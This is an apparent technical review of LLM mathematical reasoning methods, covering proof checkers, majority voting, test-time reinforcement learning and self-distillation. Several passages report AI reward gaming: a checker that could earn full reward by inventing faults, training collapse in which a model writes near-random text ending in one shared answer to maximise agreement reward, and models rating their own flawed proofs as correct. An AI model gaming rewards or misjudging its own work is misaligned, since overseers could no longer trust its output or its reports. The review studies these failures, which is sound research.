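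Suppose 20% of drafts are right (q), and the checker accepts 10% of wrong drafts (α) and rejects 30% of right ones (β). Out of 100 drafts, it accepts 14 right ones and 8 wrong ones, so 36% of accepted proofs are wrong. On a harder problem where only 2% of drafts are right, about 88% of the proofs the same checker accepted would be wrong. If no draft is right, every accepted proof is wrong, and a longer search makes it more likely that the checker will accept one.

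Requiring several passes helps a lot if the checker's errors are random, but much less if some are systematic. The last column below shows the results if 2% of all drafts contain a flaw that the checker never detects, with the same error rates for a single check.

| Passes required | Drafts needed on average, random errors | Accepted proofs that are wrong, random errors (%) | Accepted proofs that are wrong, with a blind spot (%) |
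|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 9.4 | 7.5 | 20 |
| 5 | 30 | 0.02 | 37 |

If the checker always misses a certain kind of flaw, requiring a proof to pass five checks is worse than requiring two, because each extra check rejects some correct proofs by chance but never rejects proofs whose only flaw is of that kind. Real loops also revise drafts to satisfy the checker, which may produce more of these flawed proofs than independent sampling would.

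Measured error rates show how strict a checker may have to be. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on three versions of NVIDIA's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra. It starts with 384 drafts per problem, and two of the versions check each draft eight times. The team tested the checkers on 300 proofs, many of them difficult to judge, and counted a proof as correct if an outside jury of three models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gave it full marks. The last column follows from the published rates.

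| Passes required | Wrong proofs accepted (%) | Right proofs rejected (%) | Right proofs among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 1.1 | 81.3 | 23 of 25 |
| 14 of 16 | 17.0 | 59.4 | about 50 of 80 |
| 12 of 16 | 25.4 | 30.9 | about 85 of 130 |

Moshkov and colleagues required all 16 passes because a false acceptance ends the search with a wrong proof, while a rejected proof stays in the pool, where the system can revise it or submit it if nothing better turns up. At the 2026 IMO, the checkers accepted proofs for four problems, and the official graders gave all four full marks. For the other two problems, the system submitted its highest-ranked proofs, which earned one point each. The total of 30 out of 42 was one point above the gold-medal threshold, and the run used 2.3 billion tokens. MiniMax also built its checker to accept few wrong proofs, and *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and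 colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO and 36 out of 42 on the 2026 US olympiad.

### Is checking easier than solving?

These loops assume that a model can recognise a valid proof that it would struggle to find. To check a proof, the model only has to see whether each line follows from earlier ones, without coming up with the idea behind it. Dang and colleagues compare this to the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems are hard to solve even though a proposed solution is easy to check. They think the argument supports using a model only to judge whether a proof is right or wrong. A checker that can't solve the problem itself has no way to tell whether a gap is a small omission or the whole difficulty, so its partial marks are a poor measure of progress.

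Tests of models as graders support this. In *REFGRADER*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade 90 of its own solutions to IMO shortlist problems, plus solutions by various models to the 2025 IMO and US olympiad. When grading in a single call, it separated right from wrong solutions well but gave too many points to weak and incomplete ones. On the seven-point scale, its marks were off by an average of 1.8 points on the shortlist problems and 2.3 on the others. Giving every solution the same middling mark would have produced smaller average errors, about 1.7 and 1.9 points.

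Mahdavi and colleagues then gave the model correct solutions from an online forum. The model grouped them by method, picked the group closest to the solution under review, broke that method into steps and assigned points to each step before grading. Its grades agreed more closely with human marks as a result. However, a loop working on a new problem has no reference solution to use.

Without one, models have difficulty assigning even a coarse grade. Luong and colleagues asked five models to sort 1,000 solutions into four classes of roughly equal size, from correct to incorrect. The best model, o3, was right 54.0% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

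A checker may also correctly reject a proof but give the wrong reason. A solver that relies on this error report may rewrite a sound step and leave the real flaw in place. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a test of proof writing and checking, compared the checkers' reasons with those of experts. It reports that the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, correctly rejected only 55.8% of invalid proofs when its reasons also had to be right. Requiring correct reasons lowered the models' average rejection rate by 12.3 points.

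Weak checkers catch many more invalid proofs when the proof is broken into parts. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) compares methods using gpt-oss-120b, a model chosen to be weaker than the problems require. Each method was allowed to reject at most 5% of valid proofs. On proofs of research problems, a single judge could not meet that limit without accepting every proof. A vote of 16 judgements caught 35.9% of invalid proofs, and OSVerify, which decomposes the proof before checking it, caught 58.0%.

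The most serious objection to the premise is that the solver and checker may miss the same errors. One of the two wrong proofs that the Nemotron checkers accepted relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refutes its answer. All three versions of the model gave it full marks in all eight of their checks. Models from other developers can also miss such errors. On the two IMO problems that Nemotron failed, both its own checkers and the outside jury gave the proofs more credit than the official graders did.

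A different checker can still catch some errors. The Nemotron version with supervised fine-tuning accepted eight wrong proofs, and the version trained by reinforcement learning rejected six of those. Using different solvers also helped. In a test on 30 problems, doubling the first-round drafts from one version raised the total score from 135 to 139 out of 210. Adding drafts from another version instead, with about the same number of tokens, raised it to 159.

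Models may also favour their own work. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one output tended to call the proof correct even when a separate checker easily found flaws. Checking the proof in a fresh call removes the model's earlier reasoning from its context, but not the tendencies that produced the error. In Dekoninck and colleagues' tests, Gemini overrated another model's proofs more than its own, so general leniency may matter more than self-preference.

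### Training the checker and checking its work

DeepSeek's answer was to train a model specifically to find faults. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 olympiad-style problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The checker wrote an analysis and its own score. If the expert's score was s and the checker's was s′, its reward was

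1 − |s′ − s|

provided that the output had the right format. This reward has a loophole, because a checker that gives a bad proof the right score earns full reward even if it invents the fault. The team therefore had experts grade the analyses and trained a second checker on those grades to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. Multiplying the first checker's reward by this judgement closed much of the loophole. The average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The second checker supplied these quality ratings itself, so they are weaker evidence than a fresh reading by experts would be.

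The trained checker then provided the reward for a proof writer, which also had to assess its own proof. The proof's score counted for 76% of the reward and the accuracy and quality of the self-assessment for 24%. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earned the full reward of 1. A worthless proof earned up to 0.24 if the writer correctly explained why it failed, and nothing if the writer called it perfect.

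As the writer improved, its errors became harder for people to find. Shao and colleagues had the checker analyse each new proof many times and used further calls to confirm or dismiss the reported faults. A proof received a low score if enough analyses with confirmed faults agreed on that score, and a score of 1 if no analysis found a real fault. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced all human labels. In spot checks, the labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but if every analysis missed a flaw, the proof would be labelled correct and the next checker would be trained to accept that flaw.

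For the hardest problems, the final DeepSeekMath-V2 model wrote 64 proofs and checked each 64 times. It then revised the best 64 using samples of the analyses from those checks, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Experts graded the proofs. The model solved five of six problems at the 2025 IMO, scored 73.8% on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, and got 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. All three contests took place before the model's release, so contamination is possible. However, a DeepSeek model in a similar loop also did very well on the December 2025 Putnam.

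Dang and colleagues put the maximum for such a search at about 64,000 calls, 8 billion tokens and $3,000 per problem. The number of calls matches 16 rounds of 64 proofs with 64 checks each. But if every selected proof leads to eight revisions, as the description of the method suggests, the maximum would be about eight times higher.

### A cheaper loop

Dang and colleagues designed a loop to escape cognitive wells, where revision settles on a wrong proof that the grader accepts. The loop starts with only four solutions. A strict grader is told to treat each proof as faulty until shown otherwise, and the system accepts a solution only after the grader has given it full marks three times.

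If no attempt passes, a model picks out the unproved claims that the best attempts depend on. The system gives each claim and its negation to fresh solvers, without the proof the claim came from. It stores whatever they prove and gives it to every solver in the next round except one, which starts from nothing. In the maximisation problem, the claim would be that the largest value occurs when x, y and z are equal. A solver working on the negation could disprove the claim with just the example 2, 1, 0, which would be a reason for the next round to try another approach.

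With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the method scored 87.6% on the advanced IMO-ProofBench problems, at an average cost of about $9 per problem. Compared with a single call, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 23.8% to 85.7% and that of the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 from 15.2% to 66.7%. A model with access to reference solutions did most of the grading. Human experts graded two complete runs, one using Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other Gemini 3 Pro, and their scores were close to the automatic ones.

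To test whether working on separate claims helped, the team removed that stage and let the rest of the loop use up to 2.1 million tokens per problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored 34.3%, compared with 55% for the full method. Ten runs with another model imply a standard deviation of about 5 points per run, so the difference is about three standard errors. The comparison is better evidence for the method than the team's weak direct test of whether wrong proofs mislead a model. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from hiding the old proof and how much from working on smaller claims.

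The strict grader accepted 17.2% of poor solutions and rejected 26.1% of good ones, meaning those that people gave at least six points out of seven. When the team also showed it three earlier attempts at the problem, its marks agreed much better with human ones and it rejected only 8.8% of good solutions. But it also accepted 26.9% of poor ones, and the loop's results appeared to get worse. So the best grader for a benchmark may not be the best one for deciding when to stop the loop.

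### The 2026 olympiad and First Proof

In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote) said that their systems, Celia and dots-note-3.0, had each scored 100% at the IMO, according to *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, an AFP report published by GMA Network. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. Companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam and had to submit solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human intervention and that the organisers graded the solutions. A year earlier, the systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each scored 35 out of 42, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026).

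Xiaohongshu's result also came from a loop. DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) says the company ran a variant of its model in a program that repeatedly generated proofs and used tools to evaluate and improve them. The score does not measure the released model's performance in a single call. Other models may have reached the same level, since an investor wrote on LinkedIn that four of them scored 42 out of 42 in an informal trial.

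Research problems are a harder test because nobody writes them to have a neat solution. In the First Proof project, mathematicians set ten such problems, and paid experts met for two days to grade the answers. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, as a journal might. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best system in the June 2026 round solved six or seven, depending on how borderline proofs are counted. Researchers at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University built the system around a ChatGPT model that could consult a "council" of other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it got stuck.

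ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, which itself combines several models, solved four or five. The council probably helped, but a difference of about two problems in ten could easily be chance. All four entrants together also solved six or seven, so the other three seem to have added nothing to the best system's total. They produced many bad proofs, which people had to sort from the good ones.

### Checking by a proof assistant

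A proof assistant such as Lean avoids the problem of persuasive but wrong proofs by having a program check that every step follows from the rules of logic and results already proved. Repeating the check gives the same verdict, and neither confident wording nor a shared assumption can affect it. In the earlier formula, α is practically zero, so running the loop longer does not increase the risk of accepting an invalid proof.

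This guarantee covers only the formal statement. If someone entered 8! instead of 9! in the divisor problem, Lean would accept a proof that the sum is 22, which is true for 8! but does not answer the question. A person or model still has to compare the formal statement with the original. A correct argument that the model can't express in Lean counts as a false rejection. Huang and Yang say they chose ordinary language because formal proofs are often long and hard for mathematicians to read.

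## Voting among chains and training on the vote

A program can count how many chains end in the same whole number, whereas a proof needs a reader. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced this kind of vote, called self-consistency, in 2022. Maj@k is the accuracy of the most common answer among k chains, averaged over the problems of a test. Voting does not require the model to detect its mistakes, as long as those mistakes differ from chain to chain.

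### Two problems with the same pass rate

Suppose a model answers each of two problems correctly in 40% of its chains. On the divisor problem, its errors are slips spread over twelve wrong answers, each of which appears in 5% of chains. On the problem of maximising x²y + y²z + z²x, the model assumes in 45% of its chains that the three numbers are equal and answers 3 instead of 4. The remaining 15% give other wrong answers that rarely coincide. The table shows how often each method succeeds if a random draw breaks ties.

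| Chains (k) | Pass@k, either problem (%) | Maj@k, divisor problem (%) | Maj@k, maximisation problem (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 8 | 98 | 79 | 44 |
| 64 | 100 | 100 | 33 |
| 512 | 100 | 100 | 11 |

Neither pass@1 nor pass@k distinguishes the two problems, but with enough chains, voting solves one and fails the other. The right answer needs only more votes than any single rival, so 40% is enough when the rivals have 5% each. On the maximisation problem, eight votes do slightly better than one chain because they filter out stray answers, but with more votes the popular wrong answer becomes more likely to win. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the same two causes of a wrong vote: the model's most probable answer may be wrong, or the sample may be too small to reveal which answer is most probable. Extra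 chains help only with the second cause.

Maj@k never exceeds pass@k, but it can be higher or lower than pass@1, so one model's score from 64 votes should not be compared with another model's score from single chains. On an exam full of problems like the divisor problem, the model above would score 100% with 64 votes. A model that is right 90% of the time with one chain would look worse, although its chains are far more reliable and it used a 64th of the computation. A fair comparison gives both models the same number of chains or tokens.

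### Gains on the AIME and their cost

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, tested voting on open reasoning models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. They generated 4,096 chains per problem, drew 512 of them for each vote, and averaged the results of 64 votes. They also tested a vote that counts only the chains in which the model was most confident.

| Model | Exam | One chain (%) | Vote of 512 (%) | Vote of the most confident 10% (%) |
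|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 83.0 | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| | AIME 2025 | 76.9 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| | HMMT 2025 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 80.6 | 85.3 | 89.4 |
| | AIME 2025 | 71.7 | 80.1 | 80.2 |
| | HMMT 2025 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | AIME 2024 | 91.9 | 96.7 | 97.4 |
| | AIME 2025 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 99.9 |
| | HMMT 2025 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

Plain voting added 4 to 8 points on the AIME and 11 to 14 on HMMT, where single chains left more room for improvement. To measure confidence at position i of a chain, Fu and colleagues take the K most probable next tokens and compute

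C_i = −(1/K) Σ log P_i(j)

C is large when one token takes nearly all the probability, because the other tokens then have very small probabilities. With K = 2, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, while 0.98 and 0.02 give 1.97. The last column of the table shows the result of a vote among the 51 or so chains with the highest average C over their final 2,048 tokens, with each vote weighted by its chain's confidence.

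Most of the benefit comes from discarding chains. When Fu and colleagues kept all 512 chains and weighted them by average confidence, no score in the table rose by more than 0.4 points. Discarding 90% of the chains added 3.3 points on average, but the effect ranged from a gain of 14.3 to a loss of 4.0. The losses occur when a model is confident in a wrong answer, so using confidence does not remove voting's weakness on problems like the maximisation problem. The improvement from 97.0% with a plain vote to 99.9% with the filtered vote amounts to about one more problem solved out of 30.

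By the published token counts, gpt-oss-120b writes about 0.6 million tokens in one run through AIME 2025 and 323 million for 512 votes per problem. To reduce this, Fu and colleagues built a version that cuts chains short. It finishes 16 chains, uses their confidence to set a threshold, and stops any later chain whose confidence over a stretch of 2,048 tokens falls below it. It also stops sampling once one answer holds 95% of the weighted vote. This version used 49 million tokens, which is 84.7% fewer than the full vote but still nearly 80 times as many as a single run. It scored 97.9%, while the 99.9% result requires all 512 finished chains.

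### Training on the majority answer

A developer can use votes as training labels instead of voting again on every new problem. *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with the test problems themselves. Training uses the 30 AIME problems but not the official answers. The model samples 64 chains for each problem, and a program takes the most common answer as the label. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of the chains, with a reward of 1 for those that match the label and 0 for the rest. Each round repeats the vote, so the labels can change as the model improves.

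The table shows pass@1 on AIME 2024, which Zuo and colleagues estimated from 16 chains per problem, or four where they allowed long chains.

| Model | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 26.9 | 46.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 51.7 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 | 10.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 | 0 |

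Someone with a batch of unsolved problems and enough time could use the method as it stands. But its scores are not comparable with those of a model that has not trained on the exam questions, and the low starting points exaggerate some of the gains. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 20.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B without this training, using settings that suited the model. Zuo and colleagues' MATH-500 results for the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, broken down by difficulty, suggest why the starting scores may have been low. Before training, the model solved only 25.9% of the easiest problems, a smaller share than at each of the next three levels, and wrote an average of 2,339 tokens per answer with a limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems in an average of 624 tokens. Because it had failed more often on the easiest problems than on harder ones, it probably had trouble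 finishing and presenting its answers, and any training that teaches such a model to stop will help.

Zuo and colleagues emphasise that trained models can beat the vote that supplied their first labels. After training, single chains from the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored more than 20 points above its original maj@16 on AMC problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, the margin was 3 points. The initial votes were right on 37% of the problems, so a model that only learned to repeat them every time would also have scored 37%.

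They also argue that training works even when most labels are wrong because a wrong label still gives the correct reward to any chain that ends in a different wrong answer. On AIME 2024, 92% of the initial rewards were correct even though only 37% of the labels were. But mostly correct rewards can still make a wrong answer more probable. Suppose ten chains for the divisor problem contain 82 twice and eight other wrong answers once each. The label is 82, and eight of the ten rewards are the zeros that the answer key would also give. GRPO assigns A = +2 to the two chains that end in 82 and −0.5 to the others, which makes 82 more probable. With the official answer, all ten rewards would be zero and GRPO would not change the model. The eight correct zeros also don't identify the right answer, because no chain has found it. The improvement more likely comes from problems where the vote is right,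 and from habits such as finishing on time that carry over to the other problems.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this can go wrong over several rounds, as a popular wrong answer is rewarded, gets more votes and is then rewarded again. It proposes checking answers with an outside tool before counting them. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a vote reduces all the sampled answers to one label, so a narrow win counts as much as a unanimous one.

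### How training on agreement collapses

The reward in this kind of training measures agreement, and a model can reach perfect agreement without solving anything. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority answers to three large sets of problems, then tested it on separate problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, with 32 chains per problem. At first the model improved as fast as a copy trained on the official answers. On two of the training sets, MATH and the AIME papers from 1983 to 2023, its best scores essentially matched the copy's.

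On the third set, DAPO, which has 17,398 harder problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. Because all the chains agreed, they all earned the full reward. The same thing happened on MATH when they trained for more than two passes through the data.

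Training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 did not collapse in this way. The model soon gave the same answer in nearly every chain for a given problem, which made all the rewards in a group equal and stopped the updates. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a large training set keeps the updates going, because the model continues to meet new problems on which any shortcut to agreement is rewarded.

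Three remedies were tested. Stopping training at peak accuracy worked, and 1% of the DAPO problems was enough to find the peak, but those problems need official answers. Taking all the votes from the original model before training kept the labels fixed and the training stable, with similar accuracy. Training only on the third of the problems with the clearest votes prevented collapse for three passes through that subset and needed no official answers. The jump in agreement could also serve as a warning of collapse, since a developer can see it without an answer key.

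### A consensus solution as the teacher's reference

A reward gives one number for a chain of several thousand tokens. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) use the vote to produce a signal at every token. Their method, CANON, is a form of self-distillation that replaces the reference solution with the model's own consensus.

1. The model samples 32 chains for a problem, and a program finds the most common answer.
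2. Among the chains that end in that answer, the program picks the one whose tokens had the highest average log-probability.
3. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, receives this chain in its prompt as a correct solution. It generates nothing, but computes its probabilities for the next token at each position of all 32 chains.
4. The student sees only the problem and learns to match those probabilities, in a single pass through the data.

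If p is the student's distribution over the next token and q the teacher's, the training reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence

D = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m), with m = (p + q)/2

which is zero when the two distributions agree and never exceeds log 2. Suppose a chain for the divisor problem is about to write "what remains is a power of 3". A teacher that has just read a solution with the factor 7 should find those words improbable, so the student learns to avoid them at that point.

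Gkountouras and colleagues mainly used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a model with 4 billion weights and no thinking mode. The table shows avg@32 after training on different problems, none of which came with answers.

| Training problems | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | AIME 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 30.1 | 36.1 |
| The exam itself | 44.6 | 35.8 | – |
| 83 AMC problems | 39.5 | 32.6 | 37.1 |
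| 339 mixed problems | 41.7 | – | 35.9 |

The gain of 12.1 points on AIME 2024 comes from training on the test problems. It is much larger than the noise. Repeating the evaluation with other sampling seeds gave standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points, and three repeat training runs scored 46.0%, 46.2% and 42.6%. Test-time reinforcement learning on the vote scored at most 39.3% on the same exam. On AMC, it took 8.1 hours of processor time, while CANON took 1.2.

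Training on other problems gives a better idea of what the model learned. The gains on AIME 2024 were still 7.0 and 9.2 points, but the gain on AIME 2025 was 2.5 points, within the noise, and single chains hardly improved on AIME 2026. Gkountouras and colleagues used 29 of the 30 problems from 2026 because the statement of one is in dispute. They point out that the vote improved from 51.7% to 58.6% on these, but that is a difference of two problems. Of the three exams, only AIME 2026 is certainly newer than the model's training data. As with Oat-Zero and LIMR, a large gain on AIME 2024 and a small one on a later exam is a reason for caution.

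The token limit may also have contributed to the gain. Gkountouras and colleagues cut every chain off at 4,608 tokens. When they lowered the limit to 3,072, the untrained model lost 8.7 points on AMC and the trained one lost 7.3. Many chains therefore end near the limit, and the untrained model is slightly more sensitive to it, so the gain might be smaller with a much higher limit.

Even after training on the exam, the model scored 44.6% with a single chain, well below the 56.7% that the untrained model scored by voting among 32 chains. But voting adds less after training. On AMC, a vote among 64 chains raised the untrained model's single-chain score by 18 points and the trained model's by 10.

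The gains depended on the quality of the vote. Gkountouras and colleagues pooled 1,493 results on individual problems and grouped them by the original model's vote. They called a vote confident if the leading answer had at least half the votes.

| Original vote | Results | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Right, not confident | 239 | +21.5 |
| Right, confident | 875 | +4.3 |
| Wrong, not confident | 338 | +2.6 |
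| Wrong, confident | 41 | −3.0 |

Training on the majority vote helps most on problems where the errors are random and the right answer wins the vote by a small margin, but it also reinforces errors that most chains share. Such errors were rare in these tests, but they would make up a larger share of the remaining errors as a model improves.

In *Train Ahead, Distill Back*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a separate collection of 29,434 problems, so their AIME scores do not come from training on the test. They trained a copy of the model, returned the student to its starting point, and used the improved copy as teacher wherever the student's votes were too divided. Without being given any answers, Qwen3-8B with thinking off rose from 30.6% to 72.2% on AIME 2024 and from 20.8% to 59.7% on AIME 2025, with 12 chains per problem. Distillation from the model's ordinary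 majority answers reached 61.1% and 52.2%. But Kang and colleagues measured 82.1% on AIME 2024 for the same model when it wrote long chains, so much of the gain may come from restoring a way of reasoning that the developers had already taught the model and that turning thinking off had disabled.

### New ability or more reliable use of old ability

If training only teaches a model to choose answers it could already find, the gains will stop once the model chooses them every time. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning mostly does this, even when the reward is based on official answers. They compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 8 billion, before and after training. The trained models scored higher at pass@1, but as k grew, the original models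 overtook them on every mathematics test. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at pass@128.

An example with two problems shows how the curves can cross. Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving one problem from 30% to 90% and lowers its chance on the other from 2% to 0.05%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%. Average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 56%, because the model almost always solved the second problem within 256 attempts before training but rarely does afterward.

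Yue and colleagues found that the original model could also solve nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that the trained model could solve. For two of these problems, they measured how likely the original model was to generate the trained model's chains, and found the chains typical of its own output. But a model fine-tuned on chains from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its original version at every k, which suggests that a model can learn new methods of reasoning from another model's chains.

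*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) raises the most obvious objection, that pass@k mixes ability with luck when answers are numerical and k is large. Random guessing would find the correct answer to an AIME problem within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. The original model gives more varied answers than the trained one, so it has more chances to guess correctly. Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the chains for the AIME 2024 problems that each model had solved in under 5% of its attempts. The original model had a valid chain for five of six such problems and the trained model for four of six. Guessing therefore does not explain all the correct answers, but the sample is too small to show how many it does explain.

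Papers from 2026 disagree about how general the crossing is. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) counts a crossing as real only if the trained model is significantly ahead at a small k and significantly behind at a larger one on the same problems. It also notes that a tight token limit cuts off more of the original model's chains, which can create a crossing or hide one. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a crossing for Qwen3-14B, with pass@1 up by 2.1 points and pass@64 down from 66.7% to 63.3%, but that drop would be one problem on a 30-problem exam. *INFUSER* (2026) found no crossing up to k = 128 for a trained Qwen3-8B-Base on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT or MATH-500. On the general reasoning questions of BBEH, the same model fell behind the original model from k = 4.

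An average can also hide changes in both directions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more stopped being solvable, so total pass@256 fell. Some of these changes must be due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. The paper's other experiment is more persuasive. When training used only problems that the model had initially failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult tests. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a possible explanation, which is that training makes simple steps reliable enough to combine into solutions the original model did not produce.

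CANON is a further test because its training used no official answers. On AMC, the trained model stayed ahead of the original at every k up to 64. Gkountouras and colleagues also sampled the original model at least 256 times on each problem it had trouble with, to find verified solutions for a comparison, and it solved 75 of the 83 AMC problems. The trained model's pass@64 of 94.0% corresponds to 78 problems, so it solved at least three that the original had not solved in several times as many attempts. Three is a small number, and some of the answers could be lucky. On AIME 2024, the trained model solved 20 problems within 32 attempts, up from 17 for the original, but the original solved 23 with hundreds of attempts. The training could simply have reduced the number of attempts needed to solve AIME problems that the original could already solve.

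*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that reinforcement learning mainly improves selection where a model already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its competence. These results fit that conclusion. Most of the measured gains come from problems the original model could sometimes solve, but the claim that training can never go further is too strong.

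### Gains from random rewards

A model's score can rise even when the reward contains no useful information. In *Spurious Rewards* (2026), Rulin Shao, Shuyue Stella Li and colleagues obtained large gains in mathematics by training Qwen models with random rewards and with rewards for wrong answers. According to Gkountouras and colleagues' summary, the training amplified reasoning habits the models already had, and the same rewards largely failed on other model families. Wu and colleagues instead attributed such gains to memorised problems. On either account, a gain for a Qwen model is weak evidence that it learned anything from majority answers.

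This applies most strongly to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's rise from 12.9% to 40.2% in *TTRL*, because Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect on the same model. Zuo and colleagues also found gains for Llama models, including 17.5 points for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, so the votes probably contributed something. Training with CANON on the AIME 2024 problems themselves raised scores on that exam by 15.4 points for Google's Gemma-4-E4B and by 3 to 4 points for two models from other developers.

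Gkountouras and colleagues also kept the training the same and changed what the teacher read. The untrained model scored 66.0% on AMC.

| Text shown to the teacher | AMC after training (%) |
|---|---|
| Placeholder without content | 66.6 |
| Majority answer only | 69.5 |
| Consensus solution to a different problem | 69.9 |
| Consensus solution to the problem | 76.5 |
| Solution that matches the official answer | 76.9 |

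The placeholder result shows that the procedure alone does almost nothing. But a solution to a different problem produced 3.9 points of the 10.5-point gain. Those 3.9 points cannot come from information about the problem at hand, and probably come from the model getting better at writing out and finishing solutions in general.

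## Training a model on its own reasoning with known solutions

CANON gives its teacher a solution chosen by vote, which may be wrong. Many training problems come with an official answer or a full worked solution, which is a safer guide for self-distillation. The aim is for the model to learn to solve problems on its own that it could previously solve only with such help.

### Distillation, reinforcement learning and self-distillation

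Ordinary distillation, in its simplest form, is supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning chains. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, who plays excellent moves but in positions a beginner rarely reaches. A student model that makes an early mistake is soon in a situation its training never covered. GRPO is more like playing chess without a coach and learning only the result of each game.

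In on-policy distillation, the model being trained (the student) writes the chain of reasoning, which is what "on-policy" means, and a stronger teacher gives its probabilities for every token. A Thinking Machines post quotes the Qwen3 developers' comparison of training methods on AIME 2024. A model fine-tuned on a teacher's chains scored 55.0%. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% in 17,920 processor-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. The post does not give the number of runs behind these scores. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of MiMo and GLM-5 also use the method.

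Self-distillation replaces the stronger teacher with a copy of the student that has more to read.

| Method | Who writes the training chains | Source of the signal | Signal arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's chains | stronger model | the tokens of those chains | at every token |
| On-policy distillation | student | stronger model's probabilities | at every token |
| GRPO | student | official answer | once per chain |
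| On-policy self-distillation | student | the model's own probabilities when it sees extra information | at every token |

### STaR: keeping the chains that reach the right answer

*STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), is an early method for training a model on its own reasoning. It needs the official answer to each problem but only a few worked solutions to start with.

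1. The model writes a chain for each problem in a training set.
2. A program keeps the chains that end in the official answer and discards the others.
3. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the chains they kept.
4. The improved model writes new chains, and the loop repeats until accuracy stops rising.

If the model fails a problem on every attempt, the program has no correct solution to keep, and the model learns nothing from that problem, as with GRPO. Progress therefore stops once the model no longer solves new problems in the training set.

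When a model fails a problem, Zelikman and colleagues show it the official answer and ask for a chain of reasoning that leads there, which they call rationalization. If the chain reaches the answer, it joins the training set without the hint, as if the model had found the solution unaided. But a model can justify an answer without deriving it. If we tell a model that the maximum of x²y + y²z + z²x is 4 for nonnegative x, y and z that sum to 3, it may try x = 2, y = 1, z = 0, get 4 and stop. Training on that chain would teach the model to accept one example as proof that no larger value is possible.

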